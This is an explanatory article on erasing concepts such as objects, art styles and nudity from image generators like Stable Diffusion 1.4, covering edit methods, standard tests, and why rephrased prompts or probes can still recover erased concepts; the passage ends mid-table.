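# Testing whether an image generator has really lost an erased concept

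## How concept erasure works and how it is usually tested

Concept erasure means editing a trained image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, called the target concept. The target may be an object such as a church, a painter's style, a particular person's face, or a broad category such as nudity. The edit should not damage the generator's ability to produce anything else. The other concepts that testers use to check this are called control concepts.

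Most of this research is about text-to-image diffusion models, and a surprising amount of it is about just one, Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model whose weights anyone can download. Understanding what an edit changes and what the usual tests measure requires a rough idea of how these models work.

### From noise to picture

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise. During training, the developers add a known amount of random noise to images and adjust the network's weights until it predicts that noise well. Generation starts from pure noise. The network predicts the noise in the current image, the sampling program removes part of it, and the process repeats, often about 50 times, until a clean image remains.

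Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, the latent, which is why it counts as a *latent* diffusion model. A decoder turns the finished latent back into pixels. The network that predicts the noise has an architecture known as a U-Net, and its training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\rVert^2\right]$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise that went in, $z_t$ the noisy latent at step $t$, $c$ the prompt in encoded form, and $\epsilon_\theta$ the prediction of a network with weights $\theta$.

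A text encoder turns each piece of the prompt into an embedding, a long list of numbers. The embeddings then enter the U-Net through layers called cross-attention. Each region of the half-finished picture supplies a query $q$, and each text embedding $c_i$ supplies a key, $k_i = W_k c_i$, and a value, $v_i = W_v c_i$. The layer compares queries with keys to work out how much each word matters to each region, then mixes the values into the picture in those proportions. The words therefore reach the image only through the matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$, and each cross-attention layer has its own pair.

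The rest of the U-Net also holds information about what things look like. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared the generation of two similar pictures of a car, one from a prompt with the word "car" and one from a prompt without it. The contribution of cross-attention depended on whether the word was in the prompt. Self-attention, in which parts of the picture exchange information, contributed to the car's features either way.

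A prompt alone steers the model rather weakly, so samplers use classifier-free guidance. At every step, they run the network once with the prompt and once without it, then amplify the difference between the two outputs.

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + \alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\right]$$

The first term is the unconditional prediction. The bracketed term is the direction in which the prompt shifts that prediction, and the guidance scale $\alpha$ sets how far. At $\alpha = 1$, the formula gives the conditional prediction. Gandikota and colleagues used 7.5 when they measured image quality.

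### Why edit a finished model

Developers may want to erase a concept because image generators can imitate living artists closely enough that some have sued, can reproduce the likeness of real people, and produce sexual images, sometimes when the prompt did not ask for any.

Removing the offending images from the training data and training again takes a lot of computation and only partly removes the concept. Stability AI did this for Stable Diffusion 2.0, and it took 150,000 GPU-hours, too many for a developer to repeat each time somebody finds a new problem. When Gandikota and colleagues ran 4,703 test prompts through both versions, a nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. Filtering the output takes very little computation by comparison, but anyone who has the code and weights can switch the filters off.

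Editing the weights seemed to offer a middle option between the two. The 2023 paper claimed that even a user with full access to the weights could not get round the erasure. Much of the later literature in effect tests that claim.

### The main kinds of edit

The method in that paper, ESD (for Erased Stable Diffusion), needs no training images, only the target's name. It begins from the aim of making an image less probable the more the original model would recognise the target in it:

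$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights, $c$ for the target and $\eta$ for the strength of the erasure. Bayes' rule turns $P(c \mid x)$ into a ratio of things the model can already estimate. Taking the gradient of the logarithm, and using the fact that a diffusion model's noise prediction stands in for such a gradient, gives a training target:

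$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)\right]$$

This is the guidance formula with the sign flipped. The model being edited generates half-denoised pictures of the target, and a frozen copy of the original model makes a conditional and an unconditional prediction for each. The edited model is then trained to output the unconditional prediction minus $\eta$ times the difference between the two. A thousand small updates are enough. If training has not changed the unconditional prediction, guidance at scale $\alpha$ now gives $\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \alpha\eta[\ldots]$ at sampling time, with the same bracket as before. A prompt for a church therefore pushes the picture away from churches, and does so more strongly at higher guidance scales.

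ESD comes in two variants. ESD-x tunes only the cross-attention layers and suits a target tied to a name, such as an artist's style. ESD-u tunes only the other layers, which extends the effect to prompts that never mention the target. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) incorrectly describes the original ESD-u as tuning all parameters. The wider effect of ESD-u can also alter related concepts. With "Van Gogh" as the target, it removed traces of his style from those of other painters. Increasing the erasure strength, $\eta$, removes more of the target but does more damage to unrelated concepts. With nudity as the target, $\eta = 1$ removed 83% of cases and lowered classification accuracy on unrelated objects by 7%, while $\eta = 10$ removed 92% and lowered it by 34%.

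UCE dispenses with training altogether. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, treat erasure as a least-squares problem over the cross-attention matrices. The editor picks a harmless guide concept $c_i^*$ for each target $c_i$ ("art" in place of an artist's name, say) and a list $P$ of concepts $c_j$ to preserve, then looks for the new matrix $W$ that solves

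$$\min_W \sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - W^{\text{old}} c_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert^2$$

where $E$ is the list of targets. The first sum asks the layer to treat the target's name as if it were the guide's. The second asks it to leave the preserved names alone. As in any linear regression, the answer comes in closed form:

$$W = \Big(\sum_{E} W^{\text{old}} c_i^* c_i^T + \sum_{P} W^{\text{old}} c_j c_j^T\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_i c_i^T + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^T\Big)^{-1}$$

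Solving this for $W_k$ and $W_v$ takes less than a minute and changes nothing else in the U-Net. Because the solution balances competing demands, the target's embedding usually lands near the guide but not exactly on it. In *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) blame this gap for cases where longer, more complicated prompts still produce the target.

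Two blunter methods weaken the model's ability to draw the target. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on images of the target, so that the network gets worse at denoising them. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) compared seven erasure methods in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* They stopped gradient ascent after 60 steps for most concepts and after 10 for two of them, because longer runs degrade the whole model.

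The task-vector method goes the long way round: it first makes the model better at the target. *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* (2024) fine-tunes a copy on synthetic pictures of the target, made with the unedited model and prompts such as "a photo of [object name]". The difference between the copy's weights and the original's is the task vector, a record of what "more of this concept" means in weight space. Subtracting a multiple of it from the original weights gives the edited model:

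$$\theta = \theta^* - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta^*)$$

The multiplier $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the guidance scale; Lu and colleagues set it to 1.75.

An erased target can still come back through inputs other than its name, so three further methods search for such inputs as part of the erasure. RECE, the method of *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), makes a closed-form edit, then computes, also in closed form, an embedding that still regenerates the target in the edited model. It erases that embedding too and repeats the process, which takes about three seconds in total. STEREO, as Lu and colleagues summarize it, first searches for adversarial prompts and then fine-tunes the model against the ones it found. *SuMa* (2025) reports that STEREO does resist learned embeddings but reduces image quality. In *Receler*, Huang, Chang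 and colleagues (2023) add a small "eraser" module to the model and train it against adversarial prompts, with a penalty that confines its effect to the target concept.

These methods are old for the field, and newer ones reportedly outperform them, but recent papers still use them, mostly for comparison. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (October 2026) compares against ESD-x, UCE and RECE. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) uses ESD as a baseline for flow-matching models, a newer relative of diffusion models. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) keeps UCE because it needs no retraining and does not depend on one architecture. *Empty SPACE* (2026) extends UCE's objective into a new method.

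### The usual test

Suppose someone has erased "church". The tester writes standard prompts, which are ordinary prompts that contain the target's name, such as "a photo of a church". The tester then generates hundreds of images from different random starting noise, and needs a way to decide whether each one shows a church.

For objects, erasure is usually tested with an image classifier. Classification accuracy is the share of images for which the classifier's top label matches the prompt, so a low figure is good for the erased class. Gandikota and colleagues tested ESD-u by erasing ten everyday object classes one at a time, generating 500 images per class and classifying them with ResNet-50, a standard classifier. Average accuracy on the erased class fell from 78.2% to 12.6%, but results varied widely. French horn fell from 99.6% to 0.4%, while church fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%. In some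 church images, the edit removed the crosses but left the buildings. Cassette player fell from 15.6% to 0.6%, which is much weaker evidence of erasure than the French horn result because accuracy was already low before the edit.

The alternative is the CLIP score. CLIP is a model with one encoder for images and one for text, trained to place matching pairs close together. The score is the cosine similarity between the two encodings, usually multiplied by 100. It works for anything that can be put into words, which makes it popular for art styles, but its absolute values mean little across papers. On captions from COCO, a large set of captioned everyday photographs, unedited Stable Diffusion scores 0.1592 in one Gandikota paper and 31.32 in the other.

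A third, slower method is to ask human judges. In a test of ESD-x, 13 participants rated on a five-point scale how likely it was that a picture was by the same artist as five real works. The artist's genuine works averaged 3.85, the unedited model's imitations 3.21, and works by similar human artists 3.16. After erasure, the imitations averaged 1.12.

The tester then repeats the exercise with control concepts, for which accuracy should stay high. ESD-u did worse on this test. On average, accuracy on the nine classes that should have survived fell from 78.2% to 63.2%, and in the model with French horns erased it fell to 49.4%. Gandikota and colleagues later ran UCE on the same ten classes and reported 2.6% accuracy for the erased class and 79.8% for the other nine.

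The last part of the test looks at general quality. The tester generates images from thousands of COCO captions and computes their CLIP scores, which show whether pictures still match their descriptions, and the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. For FID one passes two sets of images through a recognition network called Inception, fits a Gaussian to each set's features, and measures how far apart the two Gaussians lie:

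$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

with $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ the means and covariances. Lower means more alike. Alike to what is a choice, and it can reverse a ranking. In the UCE paper's comparison of models with nudity erased, ESD-u had a better FID than UCE against real photographs (14.16 to 14.84) and a worse one against the unedited model's own output (3.73 to 1.82). The second comparison is closer to the question of what the edit disturbed.

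Lu and colleagues put all seven of their methods through the target and control parts of this test, on ten objects and three art styles:

| Method | Target accuracy (%) | Target CLIP score | Control accuracy (%) | Control CLIP score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 24.3 | 52.2 | 28.8 |
| UCE | 4.4 | 22.4 | 75.0 | 31.2 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 21.1 | 71.3 | 30.8 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 20.9 | 70.4 | 30.7 |
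| Task vectors | 2.2 | 23.1 | 60.4 | 29.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 19.6 | 52.8 | 29.0 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 21.2 | 71.7 | 30.5 |

All the methods pass on the target, but they differ far more in how they affect the controls. The two detectors don't quite agree, since gradient ascent has the second-lowest target accuracy but the highest target CLIP score. ESD-u's target accuracy of 1.0% is also surprisingly far from the 12.6% in its original paper, given that nine of the ten objects are the same. Lu and colleagues trained it for 200 steps instead of the original 1,000, at twice the original learning rate, which may account for some of the gap. Such a score applies to one particular edited model, and generalizing it to ESD-u is risky.

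### The same test in 2026

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, propose a closed-form edit that rotates the cross-attention matrices where UCE adds a correction to them. The core of their evaluation would have looked familiar in 2023. They erase each of the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each edited model they generate 200 images with "a photo of the {erased class}" and 200 for each of the nine other classes, and have CLIP classify them all. They then combine target accuracy $A_e$ and control accuracy $A_s$ into a harmonic mean:

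$$H = \frac{2}{(1 - A_e)^{-1} + A_s^{-1}}$$

The paper measures style erasure with CLIP scores on 100 images of the form "a painting in the style of {style}", and general quality with FID and CLIP scores on 10,000 COCO captions, using the unedited model's images as the reference. Over the first five classes, the paper's method averages 4.6% on the target and 98.7% on the controls, compared with 14.0% and 98.5% for UCE and 16.2% and 85.6% for ESD. RECE, which was designed to be more thorough than UCE, does slightly worse than UCE on the target, at 16.9%. A test that uses only the target's name doesn't measure whether a method also blocks other ways of generating the concept.

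Some papers have added to these core tests. Sun and colleagues also try two published sets of adversarial prompts and prompts that imply sexual or violent content without naming it. They also apply their method to FLUX.1, a newer generator that uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. In *Beyond Text Prompts*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) introduce a score for control concepts that share the target's shape or usual surroundings because, they argue, most COCO captions have little to do with the erased concept.

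The other addition is to erase many concepts at once. Sun and colleagues erase 10, 50 and then 100 celebrities and run a face-recognition model on the generated images. With UCE, the erased celebrities were still recognisable in 2.5% of images when there were 10 targets and in 58.7% when there were 100. With RECE, the rate was 0.0% for 100 targets, but the same model produced a recognisable likeness of the celebrities it was supposed to keep only 21.8% of the time, and its FID had risen to 140.

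## Why passing the usual test does not show that the concept is gone

The usual test shows only that the edited model rarely draws the target when the prompt names it. The word "erasure" suggests that the model has lost the ability to draw the target, but a tester who concludes this from a low score is relying on an assumption the test does not check.

If a model returns a picture of a field for "a photo of a church", it may have lost the concept, or it may still be able to generate churches but now link the word to something else. Lu and colleagues trace the assumption that the concept is gone to an analogy with nonsense prompts. A diffusion model given random letters still returns a coherent picture, because the sampler only removes noise until a picture remains. Getting a field therefore makes "church" seem like another meaningless string, even though a model that can still generate churches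 could produce the same result.

### Two ways to stop drawing churches

Bayes' rule splits what a prompted model does into two parts:

$$p(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\, p(c \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is an image and $c$ is a prompt. The first factor, $p(x)$, is the image's probability without a prompt. The second, $p(c \mid x)$, measures how well the prompt fits the image. Classifier-free guidance at scale $\alpha$ roughly raises the second factor to the power $\alpha$, which makes pictures fit the prompt more closely but does not widen the range of things the model can draw.

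Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways an edit can suppress churches, one through each factor. *Guidance-based avoidance* changes $p(c \mid x)$, so the word "church" no longer guides sampling toward pictures of churches, though those pictures remain as probable as before. *Destruction-based removal* lowers $p(x)$ for pictures of churches. The word still guides sampling in the same direction, but sampling ends at a nearby picture that is still probable.

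In the preprint, the second definition referred to reducing the likelihood of generating the target. Any edit that passes the usual test meets that definition, at least for ordinary prompts. But in the version published in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Lu and colleagues refer to the *unconditional* likelihood, which ties removal to $p(x)$.

On paper, ESD is a clear case of avoidance. Its training target, with erasure strength $\eta$, corresponds to

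$$p_\theta(x \mid c) \propto p_{\theta^*}(x)\, p_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{-\eta}$$

The original model's $p(x)$ is unchanged, and only the exponent on the second factor differs, going from 1 to $-\eta$. To move away from churches at every step, the network has to keep computing the direction toward them. If UCE could solve its least-squares problem exactly, it would replace $p(c \mid x)$ with $p(c^* \mid x)$, where $c^*$ is the guide concept, and would also leave $p(x)$ unchanged.

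Real edits don't separate the two factors as cleanly, because the same weights produce both. The unconditional prediction comes from running the same U-Net with an empty prompt, so ESD-u, which changes layers that every prompt shares, can shift $p(x)$ too. Gradient ascent is ambiguous in the other direction. Lu and colleagues ran it on 500 generated pictures of each target, together with their prompts. This lowers $p(x \mid c)$, but the loss doesn't determine which factor falls. The equations suggest which factor a method changes, but confirming it requires testing the edited model.

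### A church and a barn

The two mechanisms can produce the same results on the usual test, as a small example with invented numbers shows. Suppose every image is a church, a barn or something else, and two teams have each erased "church" from the same generator. Model A redirects the word to barns, while Model B can no longer generate churches at all.

| | Churches | Barns | Everything else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
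| $p(x)$ in the original and in model A | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| $p(x)$ in model B | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| $p(\text{"church"} \mid x)$ in the original and in model B | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| $p(\text{"church"} \mid x)$ in model A | 0 | 0.9 | 0.00001 |

Multiplying a model's two rows column by column and rescaling the results to add up to one gives the probability of each kind of picture it draws for "church". The original draws a church 98.8% of the time. Models A and B never do, and instead draw a barn 99.9% and 91% of the time respectively. In Model B, the word "church" still favours churches, but the model has none left to draw, so it mostly draws barns, the next best fit.

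A tester who generates 500 images from each model will find no churches in either set, and mostly barns in both. Prompts for French horns and golf balls, which neither team tried to erase, will work as well as before. Both models therefore score zero on the target and full marks on the controls.

The two models behave differently on a prompt that neither edit dealt with, such as "a stone building with a steeple, an altar and rows of pews". If this prompt has a probability of 0.5 given a church, 0.001 given a barn and 0.00001 given anything else in both models, Model A draws a church 99.6% of the time. Model B still can't draw one, and splits about evenly between barns and everything else. The models already differed in this way, but no number of extra images from the first prompt would have revealed it.

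Model A is an exaggerated version of a common design. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) describes mapping the target to a fixed generic concept, or to an empty prompt, as the common principle of earlier methods. The paper objects that a fixed choice ignores how erasing one concept affects others, and its own method picks a suitable replacement for each target. This is a sensible way to reduce side effects, but it still redirects the target concept instead of removing it.

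An even cruder method would pass: putting one line of code in front of the unedited generator to change "church" to "barn" in every prompt. Requests for churches would no longer produce them, though the model itself could still draw them as well as before. Every control concept would also score the same as before, because the weights are unchanged. Sun and colleagues combine the two scores using a harmonic mean. On that measure, the filter would be limited only by the unedited model's control accuracy and would score higher than most real erasure methods.

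The comparison is mostly fair to UCE. If its solution were exact, the edited matrices would give the embedding of "church" the same key and value as that of "barn", so UCE would be making the filter's substitution inside the network. UCE does have an advantage over the filter, since someone who downloads the weights can't undo the swap by deleting a line of code.

### What control concepts measure

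Control concepts test whether an edit has damaged concepts it should have left alone, not whether the erasure is superficial. When the erased concept is "church", control accuracy on "golf ball" estimates how often the model draws a golf ball when the prompt asks for one. It doesn't measure whether the model can still draw a church. If the score falls, the edit has damaged the control concept. If the score is unchanged, the edit has not harmed that concept, but the same is true of a model that was never edited.

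A low target score and high control scores together show that an edit is selective, but a selective edit can still be shallow. *Where Do Erased Concepts Go in Diffusion Models?*, an earlier paper by the same group (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues), also argues that these two standard measurements are not enough to show how a method will behave in unexpected settings.

Perfect control scores might even be a reason for suspicion. Churches share towers, arches and stained glass with many other things, so a thorough removal would probably disturb some of them. Lu and colleagues report that gradient ascent and STEREO, which best resisted their later tests, also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. But such damage doesn't show that the concept is gone, because a clumsy edit can ruin images of golf balls and still leave churches recoverable.

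### How Lu and colleagues set up their comparison

The most useful study for separating the two mechanisms is by Lu and colleagues, presented at NeurIPS. They applied each of the seven methods described earlier to Stable Diffusion 1.4, targeting one of thirteen concepts at a time. Ten were objects (church, golf ball, French horn, parachute, chainsaw, cassette player, garbage truck, airliner, English springer spaniel, and tench, a freshwater fish) and three were art styles (Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol). This produced 91 edited models, which they evaluated using over 100,000 generated images.

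For each edited model, the other twelve concepts served as controls, with ten images each. A model's control score is therefore based on 120 images, and a method's average on 1,560. The researchers scored the objects with a ResNet-50 classifier. For the styles, they used CLIP similarity to prompts naming the artist in place of a classifier.

The study differs from others in its use of *probes*, tests designed to bring out residual knowledge, which is whatever in the edited model still lets it produce the target under some input, sampling rule or small change to the weights. Each probe changes something that the usual test holds fixed. One learns a new embedding to use in place of the target's name, others supply part of a picture, and another adds extra noise during sampling. The published version also includes a probe in which a small classifier steers the half-finished latent towards the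 target. The main finding was that most of the methods behave like avoidance, and that a method that withstands one probe can fail another.

The choice of targets limits how far the findings generalise. All thirteen are things or styles that a classifier or CLIP can recognise fairly easily. Lu and colleagues did not test verbs, relationships between objects, or abstract ideas such as violence, and results for a concept like "church" may not carry over to those.

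### What appears in place of the target

One of the tests, which the researchers call dynamic concept tracing, needs no special input. Like the usual test, it uses the target's name, but it looks at what the model draws instead of checking only that the target is missing.

If an edit has lowered $p(x)$ for churches but left the guidance intact, the prompt still steers sampling towards churches, so it should keep ending at the same nearby substitute, such as model B's barns. If an edit has broken the guidance, the prompt no longer steers sampling towards anything in particular, so the substitutes should vary.

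To test this, Lu and colleagues applied each edit at increasing strengths and prompted the model with the target's name at each strength. They generated 25 images per concept, encoded them with CLIP, and measured how far the average encoding had moved from its position in the original model. The earlier paper also measured how widely the individual images scattered.

With gradient ascent and task vectors, the distance grew roughly in proportion to the strength of the edit. The target degraded gradually, and a consistent replacement emerged. With ESD-x and ESD-u, the change was more abrupt and the replacements were more varied. Once the model had stopped producing the target, stronger edits made little further difference. Lu and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards the images the model produces without a prompt. That makes sense for ESD, since moving the model away from churches rules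 out little besides churches.

In the earlier paper, Lu and colleagues call the consistent replacements "memory sinks" and test whether the edit created them. They took images of a replacement from an edited model and ran Textual Inversion, which learns a new word embedding from example pictures while the generator's weights stay fixed, in both the edited and the original model. They then generated 100 images from each with the same random seeds. The original model reproduced the replacement about as consistently as the edited one, so they conclude that the replacement was there before the edit. This is probably right, but the test is lenient, because Textual Inversion can find embeddings for a great many things in an unedited Stable Diffusion model.

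Tracing reveals a difference that the usual test misses, and in the direction the theory predicts. But the published curves compare only four methods, two on each side, and the two pairs differ in other ways. Gradient ascent also damages the model as a whole, and that damage might cause a gradual drift even without the mechanism the theory proposes.

The consistency of the replacement is also an unreliable sign of whether the concept is gone. Lu and colleagues gave UCE an empty guide concept. If they had used "barn" instead, a pure redirection would have produced barns every time, and tracing would have misclassified it. They acknowledge that avoidance can sometimes yield consistent substitutes, and they present tracing as a complement to the other probes.

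They also write that "this dichotomy is not absolute", referring to avoidance and removal. Task vectors and STEREO look like removal when the test searches for a better text input, but behave differently when the test supplies part of an image. They add that future methods may need their own categories. It seems best to treat avoidance and removal as descriptions of how an edited model behaves under particular tests, and to allow for mixtures of the two. For example, a model might have lost the ability to generate half the churches it once could, and still be able to generate the rest, but with the word "church" now leading to something else.

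### What would count as success

Much of the disagreement about whether erasure "works" comes from people using the word for different achievements.

The weakest standard requires only that the model not draw the target when a prompt names it. This is a legitimate goal, and Lu and colleagues accept it as the proper aim of guidance-based methods, which may still let the concept appear in other contexts. Model A and the word filter both meet this standard. Whether it is enough for a service that keeps its weights private depends on what users of that service can change.

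A much stronger standard is that the model cannot generate the concept from any input. Lu and colleagues say that an ideal destruction-based method would leave a model that never generates the concept under any circumstances and retains no knowledge of it. No generator can meet this standard if it is taken literally. Sampling starts from random noise, which can in principle take any value. Running a deterministic sampler backwards will find a starting point that approximately reproduces almost any picture, including pictures of things the model never saw in training. If the input is contrived enough, it already contains the information about the church.

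The standard therefore needs a limit on which inputs count. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025) ask whether the starting noise that yields an erased image is about as likely as the starting noise for ordinary images. If the edited model produces a church only from noise that the sampler would practically never draw, that is weak evidence that it kept the concept, but if noise of ordinary likelihood also works, the claim of erasure is much harder to defend.

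Letting the tester change the model's weights also makes the standard stricter. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) judge erasure by whether lightweight changes to the weights bring the concept back. These changes need a limit too, because any generator can learn to draw churches with enough pictures and training.

The third standard is likeness to a model that never trained on the concept. Unlike the others, it specifies what the edited model *should* do. A model that never trained on churches would not have learned to avoid them, so by this standard ESD's active avoidance is itself a trace of the target, even when no church ever appears. Model B might pass, but only if its barns are what the never-trained model would have drawn, which is hard to guess. Stable Diffusion's text encoder is a separately trained CLIP model, so even a U-Net that never trained on churches would receive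 an embedding for "church" that is probably closer to "barn" than to "golf ball".

This comparison requires someone to train a reference model without the concept, which editing was supposed to make unnecessary. The reference model may also still produce the concept. Stable Diffusion 2.0 produced some nudity even after Stability AI had filtered its training data. Filters miss some images, and a model may be able to assemble a missing concept from parts it learned elsewhere. An edited model could therefore closely match a retrained one and still fail the usual test by producing the concept when prompted for it.

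The standards also differ on neighbouring concepts. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh should also remove the related style of Edvard Munch, and whether erasing Munch should then affect Van Gogh. They leave the question open and say that current methods can't provide that degree of control anyway. Silence on request doesn't specify what should happen to Munch's style. Inability under any likely input tends to require removing some of it, if what the two painters share is enough to reconstruct a passable Van Gogh. A model never trained on Van Gogh's paintings would still have been trained on all of Munch's, so it should reproduce Munch's style as well as those paintings allow. By this standard, an edit that makes the model worse at Munch's style removes too much.

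## Prompts that describe the concept without naming it

A standard prompt tests only one wording. Someone who wants a picture of a church can also ask for a chapel, a stone building with a steeple, or a wedding, which the model may set in a church. Trying such wordings is probably the easiest test to run, because it takes only ordinary language and is black-box, meaning that the tester doesn't need access to the edited model's weights.

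### Why a new wording can get past the edit

Most erasure methods start from the target's name, but the text encoder gives "chapel" a different embedding from "church". Each word's embedding also depends on the words before it, so "church" has a different embedding in "a small red wooden church" than it does alone. An edit to the cross-attention matrices affects all of these embeddings, but by very different amounts.

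For UCE, the amounts follow from the closed-form solution. With a single target $c$ and guide $c^*$, the edited matrix treats any other embedding $d$ as follows:

$$W d = W^{\text{old}} d + s(d)\, W^{\text{old}}(c^* - c), \qquad s(d) = c^T M^{-1} d$$

Here $M$ is the matrix that the solution inverts. Every embedding gets the same shift, from the target towards the guide, scaled by its overlap $s(d)$ with the target. For the target's own embedding, $s$ is normally close to 1. For an embedding with little in common with the target, $s$ is close to 0 and the original key and value barely change. Putting a concept on the preserve list also pushes its $s$ towards 0, so a developer who preserves "cathedral" while erasing "church" also preserves a way to generate churches.

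ESD has no such formula, and its effect on other wordings is a by-product of training on the concept's name. Only testing can show how far that effect extends, even for ESD-u, the variant with the wider effect.

### A ladder of prompts for one target

Suppose that someone has erased "church". The prompts below start with the name and move away from it.

| Rung | Prompt | What it shows if the edited model draws a church |
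| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | "a photo of a church" | The edit has failed at its basic task |
| Name with added words | "a small red wooden church" | The edit depends on the words around the name |
| Synonym | "a photo of a kirk" | The edit covers the word but not its meaning |
| Subtype | "a photo of a cathedral" | The edit has not spread from the category to its members |
| Supertype | "a photo of a place of worship" | Churches are still among the model's examples of a broader category |
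| Description | "a stone building with a steeple, an altar and rows of pews" | The model can still put a church together from its parts |
| Scene | "newlyweds on the front steps while the bells ring" | The model adds a church that the prompt never asked for |

For prompts lower on the ladder, a church in the picture tends to be stronger evidence that the model has kept the concept, but a missing church is weaker evidence that it has lost it. The unedited model will draw a church for nearly every standard prompt, but it might set the wedding at a town hall, and it might well draw Captain Kirk from Star Trek for "a photo of a kirk". Testers therefore need to compare each result with the unedited model's result on the same prompt. This matters most for the supertype, since a church is a good answer to "a place of worship". Churches there would count against the edit if the model drew them about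 as often as before.

### Added words and subtypes

Adding adjectives leaves the concept's name in the prompt, so an erasure edit should still work. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a benchmark called SEE, which combines 79 everyday objects from COCO with an optional size, colour and material. Each attribute has three possible values or can be left out, which gives 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total. The researchers applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion, generated four images per prompt, and checked the images with CLIP and three models that answer questions about pictures.

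SEE arranges its concepts in a tree, with "vehicle" above "car" and "car" above "red car". Erasing a concept should also remove everything below it. In the unedited model, CLIP detected the target in 92.7% of images across these prompts. After erasure, the figure ranged from 23.1% for RECE to 34.4% for SPM, a method that attaches a small adapter to the model. In some failures, models that no longer drew "a bird" still drew red birds.

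The target also came back more often when the prompt's CLIP text embedding was further from the target's. The formula for UCE would predict this, and Saha and colleagues found the same pattern with the other methods.

The results for subtypes are much worse. After erasing a whole category such as "vehicle", the researchers prompted for its members, with and without adjectives, and had CLIP check whether the picture still belonged to the category:

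| Erased category | Unedited model (%) | Six edited models (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle | 95.7 | 91.6–95.4 |
| Food | 94.3 | 87.9–93.8 |
| Kitchen | 94.5 | 58.9–66.1 |
| Indoor objects | 86.0 | 57.4–62.2 |

Erasing "vehicle" had almost no effect on the model's ability to generate cars and bicycles. In seven of the eleven categories, every method left the figure above 80% (the paper's text gives eight, but its table shows seven). This is probably because people caption a photograph of a car with "car", so the model's knowledge of cars depends little on the word "vehicle". Erasing a broad category by its name alone will probably leave the model able to generate most of its members.

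Erasing the variants as well may not remove the concept. Saha and colleagues erased all 63 variants of "couch" at once, and the edited models still drew couches. Erasing the variants one after another worked considerably better, but models edited with RECE or with MACE, which was designed to erase many concepts, still produced couch-like objects. Dozens of successive edits may also damage the model more generally, which would lower the target score without showing that the concept was erased.

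### Synonyms and descriptions

*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) uses more indirect prompts. The benchmark covers 206 concepts in five domains: 79 objects, 50 celebrities, 40 art styles, 30 brand logos and seven categories of unsafe content. Its 13 metrics cover five dimensions: erasing ability, retention of other concepts, efficiency, image quality, and gender and ethnic bias.

Five of the metrics measure erasing ability. Two use the concept's name, either alone or with a prefix attached ("cutecat"). The other three use synonyms or nicknames, one-sentence descriptions, and longer descriptions. ChatGPT wrote ten synonyms and five descriptions of each length per concept, although celebrities and art styles have no synonym test. To check the descriptions, four native English speakers read a sample and picked the concept from five options. They identified every object and 80% of the art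 styles correctly.

The benchmark tests ESD, UCE, MACE and two methods that rely on fine-tuning. CA trains the model to treat the target like a broader concept, such as "animal" for "cat", while FMN trains it to pay less attention to the target's name. Wei and colleagues report the share of images *without* the target. Subtracting that from 100 gives the concept reproduction rate, the share of images in which a detector finds the target. For objects, the rates are:

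| Model | Name (%) | Prefix (%) | Synonym (%) | Short description (%) | Long description (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 94.3 | 76.1 | 59.1 | 70.7 | 76.8 |
| CA | 83.5 | 73.1 | 59.4 | 74.3 | 78.8 |
| ESD | 10.3 | 9.0 | 17.9 | 32.4 | 38.3 |
| UCE | 17.4 | 13.2 | 19.9 | 22.0 | 26.2 |
| MACE | 1.4 | 2.2 | 9.5 | 23.6 | 29.5 |

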